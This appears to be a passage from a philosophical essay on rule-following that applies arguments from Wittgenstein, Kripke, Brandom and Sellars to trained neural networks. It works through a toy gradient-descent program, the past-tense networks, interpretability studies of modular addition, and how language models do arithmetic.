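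The shells give the woman a separate check on her notches, because she could get one wrong and the other right. She is therefore unlike someone who tests a memory against that same memory, which Wittgenstein compares to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that the news in it is true. A defender of Brandom might reply that the shells only show that her two records differ, and that she still has to decide which one to change. But two people who disagree are in the same position until they find out what went wrong, and she can look for the cause just as they can. Her case supports the view that correction by others is usual but not necessary, at least if she is able to think that her count might be wrong.

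### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose everyone in a village has learnt multiplication from a misprinted table and says that 7 × 8 is 54. Adults tell children off for saying 56 until they say 54, so correction by others teaches the children to make the mistake.

Kripke denies that, on Wittgenstein's view, the right answer is by definition the one that most people give. But the villagers' answers agree, so his criteria entitle them all to say that 54 is right. Someone could still show them that it isn't by asking them to count seven rows of eight pebbles. They would all get 56, and would have to give up either the table or their way of counting. But if nothing they accepted conflicted with the table, it is hard to see what Kripke could mean by saying that they were wrong. McDowell objects to communal accounts because he thinks that whether we use our words correctly doesn't depend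 on our agreement. If the villagers' custom is to multiply, they can all do it incorrectly.

Brandom also denies that the community is the final authority on what is correct. Each person can distinguish between what everyone else treats as correct and what is correct, so a single villager can hold that all the others are wrong. In *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, he replies to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who doubted that an account based on social practice could make concepts objective in this way. The doubt is reasonable, because even if each villager draws this distinction from her own point of view, it doesn't follow that there is a standard by which one of them is right.

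Pettit can allow for such mistakes more easily, because he treats the majority's view as evidence. He thinks the majority can't be wrong about matters of convention, such as whether a telephone booth counts as a box. On other matters, a whole generation may have a hindrance that people discover only later. His example is a recent suggestion that humans have evolved greater sensitivity to violet, which would explain why painters began to use it only in the 1860s. New violet pigments also became available around then, so the paintings are weak evidence of a change in eyesight. But Pettit only needs it to be possible that everyone once missed a colour.

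Ginsborg can say that the villagers are mistaken about 7 × 8 if counting the pebbles would lead them to regard 56 as appropriate. A harder case is a village where everyone says 43 after 40 and nothing would make them feel that 42 fits better. She can say that 43 is correct given what they mean, but still not the appropriate way to go on. But the villagers could say the same about our 42, just as confidently and with no more argument than she has.

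## Which rule a system that adjusts its parameters could be following

Unlike villagers who say 43 after 40, a program with a single adjustable number can't insist that it is right, but we can write down everything that happens inside it.

Suppose a program outputs w times x, where x is the number on a card and w is its only parameter. A programmer gives it three examples: 2 for the card 1, 4 for the card 2 and 6 for the card 3. On each card, the error is the program's output minus the number in the example. The objective is half the average of the squared errors, which here is

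½ × ⅓ × [(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)² + (3w − 6)²] = 7/3 × (w − 2)².

The slope of the objective, meaning how fast it rises as w rises, is 14/3 × (w − 2). The update rule is to multiply the slope by 0.1, the step size, and subtract the result from w. The programmer starts w at 0, where the slope is −9.333, so the first update takes w to 0.933.

| Updates so far | w | Output for the card 3 | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
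| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.333 |
| 1 | 0.933 | 2.800 | 2.655 |
| 2 | 1.431 | 4.293 | 0.755 |
| 3 | 1.697 | 5.090 | 0.215 |
| 10 | 1.996 | 5.989 | 0.00003 |

Each update removes 7/15 of the distance between w and 2. In exact arithmetic, w gets arbitrarily close to 2 but never reaches it.

### Three candidate rules

There are at least three rules that someone might say this program follows:

- the update rule, "subtract a tenth of the slope from w";
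- "reduce the error";
- "double the number on the card".

The first two are easy to confuse because every update in the table reduces the error. But if the programmer changes the step size from 0.1 to 0.5, w goes from 0 to 4.667, then to −1.556, then to 6.741, and the error grows each time. The program still conforms to its update rule. It conformed to "reduce the error" in the table only because she had chosen a suitable step size.

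In Hahn and Chater's narrow sense, the program may follow the update rule as well as conform to it, since its code states the rule and the machine uses the code to change w. But the machine understands the code no better than the visitor at the swimming pool understood the notice, and an engineer could build a circuit that made the same changes without any code. The program is more like Sellars's clock, and the programmer is like the clockmaker. She stated and accepted the update rule, and built something that carries it out.

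"Reduce the error" is even more clearly the programmer's rule and not the program's. To find the slope, the program multiplies each error by the number on its card and averages the results. It doesn't need to calculate the objective or check whether it has gone down. If the error started to grow, the programmer would choose a smaller step size, but the program would carry on as before.

The program conforms to "double the number" only roughly. After ten updates, with its outputs rounded to whole numbers, it doubles every card up to 134 but gives 269 for 135. Nobody may have had the doubling rule in mind. The examples could be measurements of how far a spring stretches under one, two and three weights, and the programmer could have fed them in without looking at them.

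Even so, "double the number" is the best candidate for a rule that the program follows tacitly. A single state, the value of w, helps produce every output, as Evans required. We can also tell that the program multiplies by w rather than adding the number to itself, because changing w to 3 makes it triple the number. But a sugar cube would meet Evans's requirement too. The program has no beliefs about which card it has received, so it fails Yamada's second condition, and nothing in it treats 269 as a slip. The doubling in the examples explains the doubling in the outputs, and a planet's motion has no comparable explanation, but this is only a weak sense of acting because of a rule.

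### Having a goal and having been shaped by one

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. It pursues a goal in a modest sense, since it makes up for an open window or a cold night. But it learns nothing, so it responds to 18 degrees in March as it did in November.

By contrast, once training has stopped, the doubling program's behaviour depends on its history, but the program no longer adjusts towards a target. If someone sets w to 5, the program outputs 15 for the card 3 and will go on doing so. During training, w would have moved back towards 2, so in that period the program resembles a thermostat that regulates w. But a thermostat has a dial set to 20 degrees, whereas no part of the program stores 2 as a target. The examples and the update rule together make w settle at 2.

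The finished program contains no trace of the objective either. If the programmer had used the average size of the errors, or the average of their fourth powers, the best value of w would still have been 2, so someone who found the program couldn't work out which objective she had used. An objective can therefore shape a system without the system representing it. A larger system might come to represent an objective if that improved its outputs, but better performance on the objective after training isn't evidence that this has happened.

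Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, compare systems of this kind by where the target comes from. A thermometer responds to temperature but can't detect that its reading is wrong. A thermostat compares a reading with a target, but people chose the target and designed how it is set. Wu and Xiao think a system whose target arises from its own learning differs from both.

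### Training and Sellars's reinforcement

Training resembles the selective reinforcement that, for Sellars, produces pattern-governed behaviour. The program's outputs double the cards because updates removed the departures from doubling.

One obvious difference is that Sellars's first bees already danced correctly, while the doubling program never gave a right answer to reward. Its update rule uses wrong answers to calculate which way to move w. The programmer could have used selection instead, by adding a small random number to w and keeping the change only if the error fell. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries different outputs and a reward makes the successful ones more likely, which is closer still to what Sellars described. But all of these methods would bring w near 2, because the outputs match the examples there, so it would be odd if only some of them produced pattern-governed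 behaviour.

A more serious difficulty is that reinforcement doesn't determine which pattern governs the outputs. The rule 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) fits the three examples as well as doubling does, but the program doesn't learn it because no value of w makes w times x equal to it. If the programmer adds a fourth example that fits the longer rule, 14 for the card 4, w settles at 2.8 and the outputs are 2.8, 5.6, 8.4 and 11.2, which fit neither rule. So her choice of the form "w times x" excluded the longer rule, and training only selected among the remaining rules. A child's brain presumably also makes some patterns easier to learn than others. If so, Sellars's account of how she learns the word "red" needs to include these built-in differences as well as the adults' smiles.

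### Kripke on what a machine computes

Kripke used his argument about quus against *functionalism*, the view that what makes something a mental state is its role in a system, whatever the system is made of. One version compares the mind to a program that could run on different machines. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) sets out the argument from a transcript of a lecture Kripke gave in Austria in 1984. Kripke gave his own views in the lecture, unlike in his book on Wittgenstein.

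If multiplying means giving the product of any two numbers, then no real machine multiplies, because every real machine has limited memory and eventually breaks down. Kripke explained that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can add numbers of any length but can't multiply them. To add, it can take the digits in order and store only what to carry, but to multiply longer numbers it has to store more.

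Calling the machine an imperfect version of an ideal one doesn't settle which rule it follows, because it is also an imperfect version of other ideal machines. Burgess defines *nultiplication* as a function that gives the product for numbers below some N and 0 otherwise, where N is greater than the number of particles in the visible universe. Everything the machine will ever do fits both multiplication and nultiplication.

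Kripke's main point, as Burgess presents it, is that malfunctioning isn't a physical property. This challenges the natural reply that the machine would give the product if it didn't malfunction. A machine malfunctions if it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and that depends on which program it is meant to run. Physical facts may settle whether it is malfunctioning as a multiplier and whether it is malfunctioning as a nultiplier, but not which of the two it is. We rarely notice this because our machines have designers who had a particular program in mind. If a machine fell from the sky, we would have no designer's intentions to appeal to.

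Jeff Buechner developed the argument from Kripke's unpublished talks. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (Buechner, 2011) describes the problem as a circle. To know which function a machine computes, we have to idealise its behaviour by ignoring breakdowns, but we can identify breakdowns only if we already know which function it computes. *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View* (Buechner, 2018) extends this from minds to ordinary computers and concludes that we may not have a good understanding of what a computer is. Buechner notes that if a user can stipulate which function a machine computes, it is difficult to say which user has that right.

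Following Buechner, Feser (2012) argues in *Kripke contra computationalism* that natural selection can't take the designer's place for the brain, because for any program it might have given us, another would have the same survival value. Millikan would answer that two programs can be equally useful without both explaining why our ancestors survived.

In the best-known functionalist reply, *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, Stabler (1987) argues that the standard account of computing escapes the circle. On this account, a system computes a function if we can match its physical inputs and outputs with numbers in such a way that physical laws guarantee the right outputs, provided the system operates normally for long enough. Stabler's example is a wire that carries pulses from one end to the other. If three pulses go in, three come out, so he says it computes the identity function, which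 returns whatever number it receives.

Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, uses the same wire example to argue against him. Suppose the wire can carry at most ten pulses, and if more go in, none come out. We would call it a limited device for computing identity. People on another planet might call it an excellent device for computing *quidentity*, which returns numbers up to ten unchanged and returns 0 for larger ones. By their standard, the wire is working normally when more than ten pulses go in and none come out, and they would send it for repair if it carried eleven. Like Buechner, Ramos-Díaz concludes that "normally" already presupposes one of the two rules.

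Stabler's defenders can partly answer this by pointing out that a physicist can explain why three pulses get through without mentioning heat, but may have to mention heat to explain why eleven don't. That is a reason, independent of the rule of identity, to treat carrying pulses as what the wire basically does. But an electric kettle also has a separate part that cuts off the current when the water boils, and that cut-off isn't a fault. The physical explanation of how a device stops is often good evidence about what the device is for, but a sceptic can still deny that it is conclusive.

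Ramos-Díaz concludes more than his argument supports. He thinks that because physical facts fit many incompatible rules, and people plainly follow definite ones, people must have capacities beyond the physical. But Kripke's sceptic denies that people follow definite rules, and lets the person cite any fact about her mind, physical or not. Burgess, more cautiously, doesn't see how Kripke's argument applies to functionalists who define mental states by their causes and effects rather than by a program. He also asks how Kripke would answer followers of Lewis, who might say that our answers pick out multiplication the way a diamond cutter's tap splits a crystal along an existing plane. Burgess himself finds this idea incredible.

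If Kripke is right that designers' intentions fix what a machine is supposed to do, they determine what counts as an error in the parts of a program that people write, but often not in what training produces. If the doubling program adds when its update rule calls for subtraction, it has malfunctioned, because the programmer wrote the rule. But when it gives 269 for the card 135, it has made an error only if she wanted it to double. If she wanted something that came close to her examples, 269 may satisfy her, and if she never looked at the examples, she had no intention about doubling.

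*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies the argument to language models, which are trained as if a word's meaning consisted in how people use it alongside other words. Past uses of "plus" fit both addition and quaddition, so according to the paper, Kripke gave a strong argument against this account of meaning. But a child also hears only finitely many sums. The argument therefore counts equally against the child and the language model, unless something else fixes the meaning for her and is missing from the model.

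### Rules at the level of units and at higher levels

The doubling program is about the smallest possible *connectionist* system. Such systems consist of simple units joined by connections of various strengths. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the strength of the connection it came through, combines the products, and passes on a result. The doubling program has only one connection, of strength w, so what the unit does is almost the same as what we want to know about. In a large network, the number in a single unit often corresponds to nothing we have a word for, and then a rule about units is not yet a rule about things such as verbs or people.

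Horgan and Tienson (2008), in *Rules*, accept that networks have rules for their basic units. They are concerned with rules that apply to representations and determine how one mental state leads to the next. The classical view in cognitive science is that thinking consists of steps that such rules govern. Horgan and Tienson argue that connectionism doesn't need these rules and is generally better off without them. Their view is appealing partly because generalizations about how people think have so many exceptions. A basketball player may usually pass to an unmarked teammate, but not if that teammate is injured or has just dropped two passes, unless there is nobody else to pass to. It is hard to believe that she has a rule that lists all this.

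Paul Smolensky had defended a similar position in 1988. He allowed that people sometimes consciously apply rules, as beginners do, but thought skilled and intuitive thinking works differently. His example was a network that answered questions about a simple electrical circuit. Given a well-defined problem and unlimited time, its answers always agreed with Ohm's law, as if it contained the law. It actually contained many weak constraints that pulled its answer in different directions. If the problem was inconsistent or time was short, it gave answers that violated the law but still satisfied many of the constraints. Smolensky thought rules about concepts describe such a system only approximately, as Newton's laws approximately describe objects that obey quantum mechanics.

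Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in the same year that the rules must exist at a higher level. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if thoughts have parts and mental processes are sensitive to how the parts fit together, but a network could have one of these abilities without the other. They said that if a network reliably has both because its states have such parts, it is just one way of building a classical system. Similarly, a computer may be carrying out the instruction "sort these names" even though its transistors don't contain that instruction.

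The two sides disagree partly about levels of description, but they also expect different errors. If a network really applies a rule at a higher level, its errors should look like interruptions of the rule, such as a missed step or a lost item. If the rule only approximates what the network does, some errors will make sense only in terms of the connections. Smolensky's circuit network made errors of the second kind when it ran out of time, which supports his view of that network but isn't evidence that all networks, or brains, work the same way.

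### Whether an error signal is a correction

When the doubling program outputs 0 for the card 3, the example is 6, and the difference changes w. For this to be correction in the sense of the last test, as when a teacher corrects a pupil, there must be a standard by which the output was wrong. A difference between two numbers need not mean that either is wrong. The differences work as errors because of how the programmer uses them in the update rule. If she replaces "subtract" with "add", the same differences drive w away from 2.

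The program also can't treat an example as mistaken. If she types 9 instead of 6 for the card 3, w settles at 2.643. In a long list of correct examples, one misprint would have little effect, but only because the correct ones outweighed it. If the others at Brandom's hut wrongly beat a man, he can complain that they were wrong. When adults teach a small child the wrong word, she can't make that complaint either. That supports Sellars's view that she is not yet obeying rules, but it also means that we can't dismiss training as quite unlike what happens to children.

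*The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) argues that training can supply a norm. It concerns two artificial agents that develop their own signals through reinforcement learning. According to the paper, the agents meet Wittgenstein's demand for a standard beyond what seems right to the speaker, because each has a partner and misunderstandings lower the reward.

Wu and Xiao ran an experiment of this kind. Each of two agents has one of three private states, which it sees only at the first of ten steps. At every step, each agent has to choose one action that depends on its own state and another that depends on its partner's, and they share a reward for getting both right. They can send one of six tokens, which have no preassigned meaning, or stay silent. After training, messages raised the agents' accuracy about their partners' states from 33 per cent (chance) to 91 per cent. When Wu and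 Xiao combined agents from separate training runs, messages made performance worse in 51 of 90 combinations. Whether a token is right can therefore depend on which pair is using it, as we would expect of a convention.

In another version, each agent received a copy of its own previous message at each step, and the environment replaced a quarter of these copies with random tokens. Sending a message carried a small penalty, so the agents were often silent. An agent was about 12 percentage points more likely to speak after a false copy of its message than after a true one, while its partner hardly reacted. Wu and Xiao could always recover the token an agent had selected from its internal state, but could recover the transmitted token only 75 per cent of the time. They conclude that the agent compares the copy with what it was going to send, which is the learned target they contrast with the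 thermostat's. Agents trained with copies from a different episode did not develop this reaction to false copies.

Of the systems in these examples, this agent comes closest to treating something as a mistake, but it detects only that its message came back changed. If it selects the wrong token for its state, the copy will still match and nothing will happen. After training, nothing in the agent checks whether it is following the rule in question, which is to use the tokens correctly.

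Wu and Xiao say that their agents' behaviour is consistent with a rule such as "use this token for that state", though the agents never stated or represented it. In their view, a reader's philosophical position will decide whether this counts as following the rule or only as conforming to it, and "the structural facts are the same either way". But many accounts of rule-following appeal to structure. Davies looks for common causes, and Pettit looks for agents who try to explain their disagreements. Wu and Xiao's own controls separate agents that keep track of their messages from agents that don't. Structural facts can therefore narrow the question, although more data about these agents wouldn't settle whether following a rule requires understanding it.

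In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) takes the opposite view about language models. Following Wittgenstein and Brandom, he argues that a rule-follower must have a place in a practice where others can challenge its actions and demand reasons for them. When a person talks to a language model, only the person has such a place. She judges whether the output is correct, only people answer for the consequences, and the output has no standing until someone takes it up. The model makes no commitment, so its output can be wrong without being its mistake. Fenoglio treats links between training signals and a model's tendencies as merely causal, and he doesn't count conventions that arise among models as norms until people take them up.

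A user can tell a chatbot that its answer is wrong and get an apology and a better answer. Fenoglio would say that this is only more output for the user to assess. He calls his requirement positional, and writes that "No behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion." This is a useful warning against being taken in by fluent text, but it also means that the requirement depends on how people treat a speaker as well as on what the speaker is like. Adults hold a child to what she says before she fully understands what that involves, which helps her become someone who can answer for it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a similar position.

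His criterion would also exclude the woman who has always lived alone on her island. Nobody can challenge her count of the days or ask her for reasons. If she follows a rule when she cuts her notches, then the fact that a model has no place in human practices doesn't show that it follows no rules. Fenoglio's argument is much stronger when applied to who is responsible for what a model produces, since responsibility does depend on whom people can hold to account.

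## What trained networks turn out to compute

Neural networks became part of the debate about rules in 1986, when David Rumelhart and James McClelland published one that put English verbs into the past tense. They wanted to show that a system could behave as if it had the rule "add -ed", and even make the mistakes children make with it, without containing any statement of the rule.

### The past-tense networks

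Their network had 460 input units and 460 output units, with every input unit connected to every output unit. Each unit stood for a feature of three successive sounds. A verb switched on the input units for its sounds, and the output units that came on in response described a past tense. If an output unit was wrong, the update rule adjusted the connections leading to it.

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained a network on the past tenses of ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, going through the list ten times. They then added 410 verbs, most of them regular, and went through the whole list another 190 times. The network had learnt "came" before the new verbs were added, began to favour forms like "comed" soon afterwards, and later recovered, much as children do. By the end it got nearly all 420 verbs right.

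They then tested it on 86 rarer verbs that were not in its training data. It produced "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", but it gave the right past tense for only about two-thirds of the 72 regular verbs. It produced "membled" for "mail" and "toureder" for "tour", and gave no definite answer for "jump".

In a long 1988 critique, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince argued that "add -ed" applies to any verb, whatever it sounds like, whereas the network could extend what it had learnt only to verbs that sounded like those in its training. Its only information about a verb was the sound, so it couldn't give both "rang" for ringing a bell and "ringed" for ringing a city with troops. They thought it could have learnt to reverse the sounds of every verb as easily as to add "-ed", though no language forms its past tense that way. They attributed its childlike mistakes to the sudden addition of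 410 mostly regular verbs to its training, a change that children don't experience.

These are good objections to this network. It passed the test of fit on the verbs it was trained on, but "membled" shows that "add -ed" doesn't predict what it will do with new ones. But some of the trouble came from the way Rumelhart and McClelland encoded sounds, and later networks didn't use that encoding. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a network that takes in the sounds of a verb in order and produces the past tense one sound at a time. It was right on about 99 per cent of the regular verbs kept out of training.

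So a network can conform to the rule "add -ed" almost perfectly on verbs it has never met. A year later, Maria Corkery and colleagues trained the same kind of network several times from different random starting values and tested it on invented verbs like "spling". Its preferences varied between runs and matched those of English speakers less well than an older model with explicit rules did. High scores on real verbs did not reveal this difference. They also don't show whether the network adds "-ed" or copies the most similar verb it has stored, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out.

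### How researchers look for a mechanism

Nobody can yet trace the causes of a speaker's understanding in her brain in as much detail as Evans needed. But researchers can record every number inside a network, change any of them, and run the network again on the same input. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) remarks that machine-learning researchers also use tests very similar to Evans's, in which a speaker meets a new name.

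To find a mechanism, researchers usually look for something inside the network that seems to do a particular job, alter it, and check whether the output changes as expected. In an *ablation*, they set some internal values to zero or to an average. In *activation patching*, they run the network on one input while inserting a value recorded from a run on another. Suppose one unit in the braking program is active whenever the picture contains a red light. This could be a coincidence, or a by-product that nothing later in the program uses. But if the car no longer brakes at red lights when researchers silence the unit, and still brakes for pedestrians, they have evidence that the unit helps produce braking at red lights.

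### Addition modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used this procedure on a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 50, which sum to 150, the right answer is 37. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs.

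After training, the network adds by means of rotations:

1. It places each number on a circle. At what Nanda and colleagues call frequency k, the number a is k × a/113 of a turn from the starting point. If k is 14, then after whole turns are dropped, 100 is at 44/113 of a turn and 50 is at 22/113.
2. It combines these into a position for the sum, 66/113 of a turn, by the school formulas cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
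3. It compares this position with that of every possible answer by taking the cosine of the angle between them. The answer 37 is also at 66/113, so it gets the highest possible score, 1.
4. It does the same at four other frequencies, adds up the scores, and gives the answer with the highest total.

With only one frequency, the network would have trouble separating some wrong answers from the right one. At frequency 14, moving eight numbers along brings us almost back to the same place on the circle, so the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, while the right answer, 37, scores 1. But at frequency 35, which the network also uses, 45 is almost opposite 37 and scores −0.990. Adding the scores from these two frequencies gives 2 for the right answer and about 0.01 for the wrong one.

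Nobody wrote this method into the network, and few people would think of adding that way. Nanda and colleagues found it by noticing that the network's internal values rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. They then tested this explanation with ablations. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made performance much worse. Removing everything except those frequencies reduced the *loss*, the quantity that training tries to minimise, by 70 per cent, which suggests that what their account left out was slightly harmful noise.

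Other networks use similar methods. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicates the result for 113. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that a network of a different design uses a method based on the same kind of waves, and also checks this by altering the network.

### Memorising first

The network took a while to learn this method. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs. Researchers call such a delay *grokking*.

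The network developed the circular method gradually, though from its answers alone it seems to have memorised a table for thousands of passes and then suddenly learned addition. Nanda and colleagues found this by repeating their ablations on copies of the network saved during training. For the first 1,400 passes, removing the five frequencies made little difference, as one would expect if the network were relying on memorised answers. From then until about pass 9,400, removing them did more and more damage to its answers on the training pairs, though the network still did badly on new ones. The circular method was growing alongside the memorised answers, which outweighed it on new pairs. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised answers faded and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply.

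The tests therefore give different results at different points in training. The network passed the test of fit on the training pairs almost from the start. It failed the test of prediction on new pairs for thousands more passes through the training data, although a mechanism for adding was already helping to produce its answers to the training pairs. Someone who looked only at its answers during that time would have concluded that it had only a memorized table.

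The memorised answers faded because the update rule also shrank every parameter slightly at each step, a common technique called *weight decay*. The circular method needs smaller parameters than a memorised table does, so weight decay favoured it. Without weight decay or something like it, the networks never got beyond memorising. A preference for small parameters, which is a kind of simplicity, was therefore one of the causes of the rule the network ended up with, although simplicity doesn't define which rule an agent follows.

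Addition modulo 113 also avoids Kripke's objection that dispositions are finite while the rule is not, because the task has only 12,769 cases and a computer can try them all in moments. If a network answers every case correctly, no quus-like function can match its answers and still differ from modular addition within the task. This leaves open which of several equivalent procedures the network uses.

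### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found two procedures in networks trained on the same task, this time modulo 59. One was the method Nanda and colleagues had found, which they call the Clock because we add angles on a clock face to work out that a three-hour meeting starting at ten ends at one.

In the other method, the Pizza, the network also puts the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between the two being added. On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the point halfway between 2 and 4. The point halfway between 7 and 11 lies in the direction of 9. All three pairs add up to 6 on a clock, and all three halfway points lie on the line from 3 to 9. Each possible answer has such a line, so the network can get the answer by finding the line nearest to the halfway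 point. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

The method can't distinguish between pairs of numbers that are exactly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 12 and 6 is the centre, and so are the midpoints between 1 and 7 and between 2 and 8, but the answers are 6, 8 and 10. No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are, and a single circle handles those pairs badly. The networks compensate by using several circles.

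A network that uses the Pizza, unlike one that uses the Clock, should therefore give a lower score to the right answer when the two numbers are nearly opposite on its circles. Zhong and colleagues tested this on two networks that differed in their *attention*, the part of a transformer that lets it weight some inputs more than others. In one network, they had fixed the attention weights to be always equal. When they reduced that network to a single circle, a formula based on the Pizza accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75 per cent for one based on the Clock. Its accuracy with that one circle was 32.8 per cent, and it failed completely at certain distances between the two numbers. In the network with ordinary attention, accuracy didn't depend on the distance.

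Zhong and colleagues also compared how much an answer's score would change if they slightly moved the position of one input number or the other. The two effects should be the same in the Pizza, because the midpoint between two positions doesn't depend on their order, but they generally differ in the Clock, which multiplies the inputs' coordinates together. On a scale where 100 per cent means identical effects, the network with fixed attention scored 99.37 per cent and the ordinary one 33.36 per cent. When the researchers gradually increased the strength of attention across training runs, the learned method switched quite sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, at a point that also depended on the network's size.

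These networks learned from the same examples, unlike Quine's Danish schoolboys, who had different lessons. They give the same answers in all 3,481 cases, but they differ in how strongly they favour the right answer over others and in which sums they get wrong after the same damage. Quine wanted a difference of this kind before he would say which of two equivalent grammars a speaker follows, so the experiment meets his demand. It refutes the stronger view that nothing could ever show which of two rules a system uses if the rules agree about every case.

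In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the methods differ less than they seem to, because both are versions of one method that resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 meets both. Networks that add modulo 59 or 113 can't split the problem exactly this way, because those numbers are prime. But each frequency still favours a spread-out group of possible answers, and the right answer is in every group.

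They compare the Clock and the Pizza to two versions of a search program that store their lists differently. The evidence for a shared outline is fairly broad, since they trained networks of one to four layers, with several designs and many moduli, and could replace most internal values with simple waves without losing accuracy. But the networks still differ in ways that matter. The Pizza still has its weak spot, and predicting which sums a damaged network would get wrong requires knowing which version it used. This is the problem of levels that Hahn and Chater raised. Two networks can use the same method under one description and different methods under a more detailed one, and the experiments support both descriptions.

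### How language models add

The networks that add modulo 113 or 59 do nothing else. A language model learns arithmetic as a small part of learning to continue text, and its method seems less tidy.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models with between 6 and 70 billion parameters, mainly Llama3-8B. They gave Llama3-8B short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced some of its internal values with those from other problems to find which parts of the model affected the answer. The parts they identified accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance. In the model's later layers, only about 200 units per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were needed for an answer.

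Many of these units respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active for subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the score of every answer in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. No single unit determines the answer, but many of them slightly raise the score of 158, which ends up with the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They sorted 91 per cent of the important units into types like these.

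To test the account, they silenced all the units of one type and gave the model two sets of problems it had previously got right. Accuracy on problems that matched the pattern fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 per cent, and it fell less on the others. The drop on matching problems would be larger if each problem depended on a single type, but several types support every answer. When they silenced the units that ought to matter for one particular problem, the model did much worse than when they silenced the same number of other units.

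The account convincingly explains the last steps but not all of the arithmetic. A unit can respond to answers between 150 and 180 only if the model has already combined the two numbers, at least roughly.

Anthropic's March 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model produces a rough estimate, near 92. Another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Only one number within five of 92 ends in 5, so the model outputs 95. The features for "6 plus 9" are also active in very different texts. In a list of references, for example, they helped the model predict the year of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume came out in 1960. That year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995.

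The journal example is good evidence that the model doesn't simply remember "36 + 59 = 95", because the same mechanism handles sums that look nothing alike. Evans wanted a common cause of this kind behind a speaker's understanding of different sentences. But the researchers reported that their method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the inputs they tried, so a case this clear may not be typical.

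In both studies, the models answer with the number that best fits several partial constraints, much as McCracken and colleagues say of modular addition. The models may be closer to Perruchet and Pacteau's students, who could have judged strings of letters by many small rules about pairs, than to a child who adds column by column. One reason may be that Llama3-8B receives any number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, so "226" isn't divided into digits. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that receive one digit at a time might work differently.

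### Longer and stranger sums

A child who adds by columns can handle longer numbers by repeating the same step. If a model relies on partial constraints suited to short numbers, it has no such step to repeat, so we should expect it to make errors on longer ones.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, which applies Kripke's argument to language models. They trained several small models on 50,000 sums each, with numbers up to a certain length, and then gave them sums with longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. Some models had ordinary training on text. For others, the researchers added a code for the value of each number and trained the model's internal states to keep track of columns. In a further condition, each digit came with a label for its column.

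| Model | Longest numbers in training | Training | Correct within trained lengths | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | ordinary | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | value code | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | ordinary | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | value code | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
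| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | column labels | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | ordinary | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | value code | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

People also make more mistakes in longer sums, but their accuracy doesn't fall as sharply as Qwen3-0.6B's. If the model added column by column and slipped at a constant rate, its 76 per cent accuracy on numbers of up to 20 digits suggests it would get about half of the 24-digit sums right. With ordinary training it got none right, so its errors don't look like slips in a procedure that otherwise works.

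The errors may still come partly from misreading the numbers. A model trained only on numbers of up to 20 digits may fail to match the digits that belong in the same column of a longer sum, just as a person can't add two numbers correctly if they are printed out of line. The column labels contain no information about carrying, yet they raised accuracy on the longest numbers from 0 to 34 per cent. Barman and colleagues accept that their test doesn't fully separate a failure to handle long numerals from a failure to apply the rule.

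An earlier study supports the first explanation. In 2024 Sean McLeish and colleagues, who devised the column labels, trained transformers from scratch on sums of up to 20 digits, and their best models got up to 99 per cent of 100-digit sums right. So a transformer can learn from short sums to do much longer ones, though a pretrained language model fine-tuned on sums may not. The models in the table are also far smaller than the strongest current ones, and they had to answer without writing out any steps.

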